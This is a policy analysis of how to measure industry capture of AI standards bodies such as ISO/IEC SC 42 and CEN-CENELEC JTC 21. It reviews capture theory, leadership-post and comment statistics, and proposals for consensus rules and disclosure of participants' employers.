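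This would do more to remove the threat of withdrawn funding than outside directors would. But someone else would have to pay, and the commentary does not name a funder. Governments and charitable foundations are the obvious candidates. Writing standards should cost far less than running large tests, so the sum may be manageable.

Another of their proposals could bind the labs without a new law. Each company would sign a multi-year agreement to provide funding and access to its models, including those it uses only internally. If a lab withdrew either one early, the authority could sue for breach of contract. The agreement could also require a lab to delay release after a failed test. But the labs would be bound only until the agreement expired, and the authority would need directors willing to take a founding lab to court.

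Press reports say the authority plans to certify outside auditors, which would partly meet Bengio's request. The plan's value would depend on who chose and paid the auditors. If a lab hired its own auditor from a list approved by a body the labs had founded, the auditor would depend on the industry for both its fee and its place on the list. Assigning auditors from the list at random and paying them from a common fund would be better and would not need legislation.

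These measures could deter a founding lab from ignoring the authority. None would apply to Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer that chose not to join. Pressure on those companies could come only from a law, or from customers and insurers who refused to deal with non-members.

### Founding power and leadership posts

Two of the Forum's four founders, one of Appia's 13 initial members and two of the three companies planning the authority are stand-alone labs. On the broad count of frontier labs, those numbers rise to four, three and three. The labs can adopt a charter for the authority without anyone else's approval, although they may want the government's endorsement. In SC 42, by contrast, even a convenor works under rules that others wrote, and national bodies vote on the texts.

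A list of officers could show almost none of this power. If the labs appoint a respected outsider as chief executive and give independent experts most of the board seats, both counts of leadership posts could be close to zero, even though the labs would have chosen the first leaders and probably written the first definition of a frontier model. If Congress later required companies to pass the authority's tests, those early choices could gain legal force.

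Founders can also give this power away, as Google largely did when it accepted one of eight votes over Agent2Agent. The authority's charter will show whether the three labs intend to do the same, particularly in its clauses on who appoints the second board, who can amend the charter and what happens to a founder that leaves.

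## How capture of a standards body should be measured

A claim that companies have captured a standards body needs several kinds of evidence, because the companies that hold influential posts may not be the ones that get what they want. The large technology firms that reportedly wanted Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 had people in influential posts but did not get their way. The companies that lobbied over the EU's Code of Practice got several of the changes they wanted, although they held none of the drafting posts.

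### What counts as capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, recounts the classic theory of capture, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971. Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation and that the rules work mainly in its favour. He also argued that established firms often welcome strict rules, such as licences, because they keep newcomers out. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research separated a narrow meaning of capture, in which a regulated monopoly comes to control its regulator, from a broad one that covers any influence of special interests on government. The broad meaning is too loose to test, since almost any company that answers a consultation would qualify.

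Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, demanded more proof. They argued that anyone who alleges capture should set out what the public interest required, show that the rule moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted to bring this about.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) applies a similar test to US policy on general-purpose AI. It defines policy as captured only if industry influenced it and the result does not serve the public. That result can be a rule that is too weak, or no rule at all. According to the paper, most commentators on AI use “capture” only in Stigler's sense, for incumbents who support strict licensing to block new competitors.

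This test was designed for government agencies and needs some changes to fit a private body. If a serving Microsoft employee ran the government office that writes a country's AI regulations, that alone would be a scandal. In SC 42, a Microsoft employee can convene a working group because the system relies on companies to supply experts. Industry's presence in a standards body is therefore not evidence of capture. The evidence has to be more specific, such as an undisclosed employer, a post used for the employer's benefit, or a text that changed in the employer's favor.

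The public interest is also harder to identify for a standards body than for an agency, which has a statute that sets out its purpose. JTC 21 has something close to such a statute in the AI Act, but SC 42 writes standards for 49 participating countries with different laws, so it has no single mandate to be judged against.

A private standard also does little harm until somebody relies on it. Wei and colleagues class influence over standards bodies as an indirect route to capture, because the body's work must in turn affect public policy. EN 18286 meets that condition because following it gives a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, while a vocabulary standard that no law or contract mentions fails to meet it.

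Finally, the injured party may be another company. Mueller and Yoo describe how a large firm can steer a standard towards a design that raises smaller rivals' costs, or wait until a standard depends on its patent and then demand a high fee. One company could capture a committee at the expense of the rest of its industry, and counting "industry" seats would not reveal this.

### Share of members

The simplest measure is the share of a committee's experts who work for a given company, so four people out of 200 would be 2 per cent. The data come from national bodies' membership lists where these are published, and otherwise from sources like LinkedIn, as in the count of 143 people on JTC 21.

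The typical error is to treat everyone on a membership list as equally active. India's national body, for example, could not get a reply from many of its SC 42 experts. A second error is to overlook consultants' clients, which a list omits if it names only the consultants' own firms.

In bodies where countries vote, a company's reach matters as well as its headcount. Reach is the share of voting countries whose mirror committee includes someone from the company. If a company had ten experts in SC 42, all on the US committee, it would reach one of the 49 voting countries, or 2 per cent. If the ten were spread over ten voting countries, its reach would be 20 per cent.

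### Share of leadership posts

The second measure is a company's share of the leadership posts whose holders' employers are known. It is more useful when compared with the company's share of active participants. A company with 20 per cent of the posts and 10 per cent of the participants has an over-representation ratio of two.

The best model for measuring capture is Baron and Kanevskaia's *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (2021). They asked whether people become chairs because of who they are or whom they work for. They studied 3GPP, which writes mobile phone standards and whose participants represent member companies, and the IETF, which writes internet standards and whose participants act as individuals. From the two bodies' websites they collected 310,685 attendance records covering 43,209 people, dated between 1994 and 2019. They also collected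 between 17,900 and 19,000 records of who chaired a working group meeting (the paper gives two totals).

One study assigned each employer to its ultimate parent company, on the usual assumption that the parent decides how a firm behaves. This works for counting Big Tech, but it would merge Google DeepMind with the rest of Google. To identify frontier labs, a study of AI committees would also have to record which division each person works for.

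The table compares attendees and chairs in the years 2014 to 2017. The five largest participants were Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm.

| | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the five largest participants | 25% | 45% | 15% | 32% |
| From the 20 largest participants | 52% | 82% | 20% | 37% |
| Based in China | 19% | 8% | 9% | 4% |
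| Average number of meetings already attended | 57 | 113 | 11 | 33 |

The five largest companies had an over-representation ratio among chairs of 1.8 at 3GPP and 2.1 at the IETF. Meeting attendance, rather than dominance by big companies, may explain these ratios. Chairs had attended two or three times as many meetings as other people (last row), and large companies send people to a lot of meetings.

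To separate the two explanations, Baron and Kanevskaia took each vacancy in an existing group and counted everyone who had attended in the previous year as a possible candidate. This covered 110 appointments at 3GPP and 585 at the IETF. They then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic, including employer, attendance and patents, raised a candidate's chances. For the IETF, the characteristics also included emails to the group and authorship of its documents.

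Experience mattered most. The estimates imply that each extra working group meeting attended in the previous year multiplied a candidate's odds at 3GPP by about 1.8. After adjustment for experience and expertise, working for one of the largest companies no longer gave candidates a statistically significant advantage at 3GPP, but working for one of the five largest still did at the IETF.

This is the reverse of what one might expect, because the IETF is the body that treats people as individuals. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that explicit balancing may help. Under 3GPP's rules, a group's chair and vice-chair should not come from the same group of companies or the same region if anyone else is available. SC 42's working group experts also act in a personal capacity, so the finding is a reason not to assume that this weakens their employers' influence, though two organisations are too few to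 settle the point.

The study is weak as a test for capture mainly because companies pay for the experience. An engineer whose employer funds 100 meetings becomes a strong candidate on merit, while a charity's expert who can afford ten does not. Baron and Kanevskaia acknowledge that they cannot separate a person's own qualities from those an employer made possible. They reply that people keep their experience when they change jobs, which is true, but it also means a company can hire people who already have it. The research centre behind the study has received money from Qualcomm, one of the five largest participants, and from Intel.

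*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, a book chapter by Baron and Kanevskaia, found that Huawei had recruited far more people with standards experience than any other company. The chapter's records give opposite results when counted by country and by company. People from China held a smaller share of chair positions than of attendances, while Huawei, like other large companies, was over-represented among chairs.

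A share of leadership posts also needs a benchmark. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) compared countries' leadership posts in ISO and IEC with several indicators of each country's innovation output. China had gained many posts, but mostly in line with its growing economy and innovation, while European countries held more than their innovation would predict. The report concluded that no capture was yet apparent. By that benchmark, a company that does a lot of AI research deserves many posts. If the benchmark were the number of people affected by AI, almost any corporate share would look too high.

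Even a perfect count of leadership posts shows only who had the opportunity to influence standards. Officers sometimes misuse their posts, but proving it requires evidence of what they did. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), which Baron and Kanevskaia cite, the US Supreme Court held a standards body liable under antitrust law after committee volunteers had used its authority against a competitor.

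### Activity, and the claim about 80 hours a week

The third measure is a company's share of the work, calculated separately for attendance, comments filed and passages drafted. Minutes, mailing lists and comment files supply the data. The W3C study did not count this kind of work.

The typical error is to measure capture by the amount of activity, when one comment that deletes a requirement matters more than 50 that correct punctuation. Mueller and Yoo point out that activity is also lopsided in government rule-making, citing a study in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. An imbalance in a standards body is a real concern, but it does not show that a government agency would do better.

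ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) states that Big Tech staff active in AI standards "attend up to 80 hours a week", and that this gives them disproportionate influence over what committees decide. Its footnote cites one page of the paper by Roberts and Ziosi, where the figure comes from one anonymous interviewee out of 50.

The interviewee was contrasting Big Tech's paid specialists with civil society's part-timers. Eighty hours a week is more than 11 hours a day without a day off, so the interviewee was probably exaggerating to make a point. Nobody had measured anyone's hours. The ITU's version turned a remark about some people's total workload into a general statement about how long Big Tech staff attend.

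The ITU's claim about influence has better support than its 80-hour figure, because several of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that certain Big Tech companies had significant influence. But both publications take the 80 hours from the same remark, so citing them as independent evidence counts it twice. Attendance records, which committees already keep, would be much better evidence.

### Share of proposals that reach the final text

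The fourth measure tracks influence more closely. It is the share of a company's proposals that the committee adopted, compared with the share adopted from everyone else.

The share of a company's comments that a committee accepts can mislead as a measure of influence. Suppose one company files 200 comments and the committee accepts 150, nearly all of them corrections to spelling and cross-references. Another company files five and the committee accepts one, which makes outside testing optional. The rates are 75 per cent and 20 per cent, but the second company has changed what the standard requires. People who don't know who sent each comment should first grade how much it would alter a requirement, and in which direction. Only the substantive comments should then count towards the rate.

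A company's acceptance rate would still be an imperfect measure of its influence. A company may lower its rate by asking for far more than it wants, or raise it by holding back requests it expects to lose. The committee might have made a requested change anyway. A company whose own document served as the first draft needs few comments because its preferences are already in the text, so researchers would also have to trace passages back to their origin. The notes in the European draft of EN 18286 partly allow this for passages from ISO/IEC 42001.

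No published acceptance rates seem to exist for SC 42 or JTC 21, and outsiders can't normally see the comments. The EU Code is easier to study because the drafts are public and some lobby papers have leaked, which let researchers match the change on discrimination to requests from Google and Microsoft.

### Distance from a public-interest benchmark

The fifth measure is the only one that directly addresses the first two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test. The researcher lists what the public interest requires and calculates the share of those requirements that the standard fails to meet. Suppose a law implies 20 requirements. If an early draft misses four and the final text misses nine, the share has grown from 20 to 45 per cent, which is a shift away from the public interest. To show capture, the researcher must also find evidence that companies asked for the changes and had a way to bring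 them about.

For JTC 21, researchers would compare successive drafts with the AI Act and the European Commission's request to the standards bodies. The Commission already makes this kind of comparison when it decides whether to cite a standard, and it also made one for ISO/IEC 42001.

The typical error is choosing a benchmark that guarantees the answer. Roberts and Ziosi give an example from discrimination law. Under the US "four-fifths rule", a selection process may be discriminatory if a protected group's success rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. If an employer's software shortlists 50 per cent of men and 41 per cent of women, the ratio is 82 per cent and the software passes. One of their interviewees said that a system following this rule would be illegal in Britain. The same standard could therefore be close to the public interest in one country and far from it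 in another.

Wei and colleagues decline to say which outcomes count as capture of AI policy, because people disagree about what the policy is for. A researcher can still make progress by choosing a benchmark before looking at the lobbying, then repeating the analysis with a different benchmark. If a text falls short of both a consumer group's benchmark and a small-business association's, the finding does not depend on one group's values.

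The AI Act does not fix how much risk is acceptable, so a standard can satisfy every article and still leave companies a great deal of freedom. The distance between the standard and the statute would then be zero, but critics could still reasonably object to the standard.

### What a count of zero shows

No stand-alone lab is among the known employers of SC 42's officers. This absence is only weak evidence that something keeps the labs out, as simple arithmetic shows, and it does not establish that they have no influence.

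If labs supply a share *p* of a committee's experts, and 15 convenors are drawn at random from them, the chance that none comes from a lab is (1 − *p*) to the power 15. The labs' true share is not public, but at 2 per cent the chance is 0.98 to the power 15, or about 74 per cent. The table uses a committee of 800, roughly the size of SC 42.

| Labs' share of experts | People out of 800 | Chance of no convenor from a lab |
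|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 74% |
| 5% | 40 | 46% |
| 10% | 80 | 21% |
| 18% | 144 | 5% |

Frontier labs would have to supply about 18 per cent of the experts before their absence from the leadership posts became statistically surprising at the usual 5 per cent threshold. No source suggests that their share is close to that.

Finding no convenors from labs is even weaker evidence than the table implies. Committees do not choose convenors at random, and Baron and Kanevskaia's results suggest that newcomers are less likely to be chosen than their numbers would predict. The SC 42 table also lists employers for only two of the 15 convenorships. If labs supplied 10 per cent of the experts and convenors were chosen at random, the chance that neither of those two came from a lab would be 81 per cent.

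We can learn more from a count above zero. If labs supplied 2 per cent of the experts and held three of the 15 convenorships, the chance of their getting at least three in a random draw would be about three in a thousand. Luck would then be an unlikely explanation, but the labs might hold the posts because of their expertise rather than through capture.

Counts of leadership posts don't measure influence by other routes. A lab with no convenors could still lobby the Commission, supply the methods that a standard copies, or write a protocol that becomes widely used.

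### Two lists of those other routes

Two research teams have tried to list the ways in which AI companies influence rules. One team, Wei and colleagues, identified 15 mechanisms and interviewed 17 experts from academia, government and civil society. Fifteen of the experts mentioned agenda-setting, which includes steering discussion towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying legislators, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information.

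Two of the 15 mechanisms apply directly to standards bodies. "Private regulator capture" means influencing private organisations that do a regulator's work, such as auditors and standards bodies. Wei and colleagues suggest non-industry funding as a remedy. "Procedural obstruction" includes repeatedly stalling discussion in a standards committee. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected this in JTC 21.

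The interviews show what informed people worry about, but not how often a mechanism is used or whether it works. They cover only US policy, and the three groups interviewed did not include industry staff, who might have described the same events differently.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports and draft the list. The team then looked for the mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Twenty-five of the articles came from the experts' own collection, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act.

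Two of the 27 mechanisms concern standards: setting them in a consortium that leaves out other stakeholders, and using a dominant market position to dictate practice, as Nvidia arguably could with CUDA. The first would fit the Standards Authority that three labs are planning, if they exclude outsiders from the drafting. Neither fits SC 42 well, because its national bodies can appoint experts from outside industry.

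The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' collection but 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. The "revolving door", in which people move between government and industry, appeared in 24 per cent of the experts' collection and 5 per cent of the Reuters stories. These figures reflect what journalists reported and what the experts had noticed, so they are not rates of capture.

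Labelling the articles was difficult too. Two people read each one independently. Before discussing their labels, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. After discussion, they kept only the labels they agreed on. This procedure is reasonable, but a different pair of readers might well have reached a different total from 249.

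Many of the instances would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. One of the most frequent categories was evasion of the law, such as breaches of copyright or privacy rules, but a company that breaks a rule has not changed it in its favour. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what effect it has. They also group OpenAI and Anthropic with Microsoft and Meta as "Big AI", so readers cannot tell from the totals which kind of company used which mechanism.

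The lists are most useful for showing where else to look. Someone who finds no sign of capture in a committee's records should still check who funded the research the committee relied on and who decided which projects it would take up.

### Do rival companies check one another?

Mueller and Yoo dispute the fear of corporate dominance. They argue that companies in different parts of the AI industry have competing priorities, so none can easily run a committee for its own benefit.

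The argument works well when a clause moves costs from one company to another. A firm that builds a hiring tool wants the model's developer to supply detailed test results, because otherwise the firm has to do the testing itself, while the developer would prefer to supply less. Each has a reason to examine the other's proposals closely, and the public may benefit from the stricter disclosure duty that the tool's builder wants.

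Competition between companies is a poor check on capture when a clause moves costs from all of them to the public. A requirement to let rejected job applicants challenge a decision would cost both the developer and the application firm money without giving either an advantage over the other, so both can save by weakening it. Google and Microsoft compete fiercely, but they made the same request about discrimination in the EU Code.

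Baron and Kanevskaia argue that firms with moderate stakes often leave leadership to the biggest participants, because their interests overlap and leading is expensive. They offer this as a reason for their predictions and do not test it separately. If they are right, even 40 medium-sized companies on a committee may add little opposition to the largest four.

Mueller and Yoo accept part of the objection, writing that competing commercial interests do not by themselves stop companies from crowding out other participants or guarantee a result in the public interest. They give the example of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names and has tried to solve this problem through its structure. It divides its policymaking groups by type of stakeholder, draws its board from varied constituencies and has several review procedures. People still complain that the companies that run and sell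 domain names have too much influence there.

A researcher could test the argument properly by using comment records to check, for each disputed duty, whether any company had argued for the stricter version. If companies did so in most cases, rivalry would be having much of the effect that Mueller and Yoo expect. If they did so only on technical compatibility, and hardly ever on the rights of people who take no part in the drafting, the critics would be right about the clauses that matter most to the public.

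### Requiring consensus within each class

Mueller and Yoo suggest a rule change that would better protect non-industry groups. They imagine a body in which civil society makes up 15 per cent of participants and most of that group objects to a proposal. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the leadership could still declare consensus if nearly everyone else agreed and the body had made a genuine effort to resolve the objection.

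For example, in a body of 100 participants, 12 of the 15 civil society members might object to a proposal that the other 88 participants support. If the rules required consensus within each class of stakeholder, the proposal would fail, because 80 per cent of the civil society class opposes it. The companies would have to offer a change that most of the 15 could accept.

This would directly address the problem of shared interests, since industry could no longer outnumber everyone else on a duty that all companies dislike. It would also reduce the value of sending extra employees, because a tenth person from Microsoft would add weight only within the industry class.

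The drawback is that every class, including industry, gets a veto. If companies could block any clause they disliked, the rule might produce weaker standards than the present system. Whether it did would depend largely on what happens when the classes don't agree. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to comply with the AI Act whether or not a standard exists, so they have a reason to compromise. Where no law applies, companies can block a standard and carry on as before.

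A class rule also makes classification much more important. The JTC 21 figures show how much the result can depend on which class consultants are assigned to, and a company that pays a consultant or funds an academic could gain influence in a second class. Because ISO's formal votes belong to countries, the rule would have to apply inside its working groups or national mirror committees. A small country might have only one civil society expert, who would then have a sole veto.

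A milder version would avoid most of these problems. No class could block a text alone, but if a majority of any class objected, the committee would have to publish its reasons for going ahead and hold a second vote with a higher threshold.

### What a standards body would have to publish

Most of these measures currently fail because the records are private or incomplete. The United States Studies Centre recommends that standards bodies publish votes, submitted proposals and levels of contribution where possible. Testing for capture by companies also requires information on who pays the people involved. Six items would be enough to calculate the first four measures and supply much of the evidence for the fifth.

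| Item | What the body would publish | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Each expert's employer, division and parent company | To count Big Tech and frontier labs separately |
| Client | Anyone who pays a consultant or academic for standards work | To show interests that the employer's name hides |
| Post | Every chair, convenor, secretary, editor and head of delegation | To compare a company's share of posts with its share of experts |
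| Dates | When each job, post and period of membership began and ended | To show who employed an editor while the committee was writing the text |
| Comments | The text, the sender's organisation and the committee's decision | To measure activity and the share of proposals adopted |
| Votes | Each country's vote, and how its mirror committee reached it | To show whether one company's staff shaped several national positions |

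Records of membership dates should include attendance, since a member who joined in 2022 may have attended no meetings after 2023. The public-interest benchmark would have to come from legislation or outside researchers rather than the committee itself.

Standards bodies can publish participants' employers and still attract many companies, as 3GPP and W3C do. 3GPP's attendance records list each person's affiliation, and W3C names the employers of the people in its groups. Voluntary disclosure leaves gaps, however. Baron and Kanevskaia could establish an affiliation for only 87.5 per cent of IETF attendances, even after using email addresses and filling in missing entries from other meetings. A body that wanted complete data would have to require people to state their employer when they register.

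If privacy law or a code of conduct prevents a standards body from naming ordinary members, the body could give each member a permanent number and publish it alongside their employer. Researchers could then follow an expert across committees without knowing who the person is. Officers have a weaker claim to anonymity because they have authority over other people's proposals, and SC 42 already publishes its officers' names.

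Publishing comments raises the most serious difficulty. Experts may speak less freely if a customer or competitor can read every suggestion the next day, and CEN and CENELEC would object to releasing passages from drafts of documents they sell. Both concerns weaken once the standard is published. A standards body could then release the comments and its decisions on them, with long quotations from the draft removed. Outsiders could still check which organisation asked for each change and whether the body accepted it.
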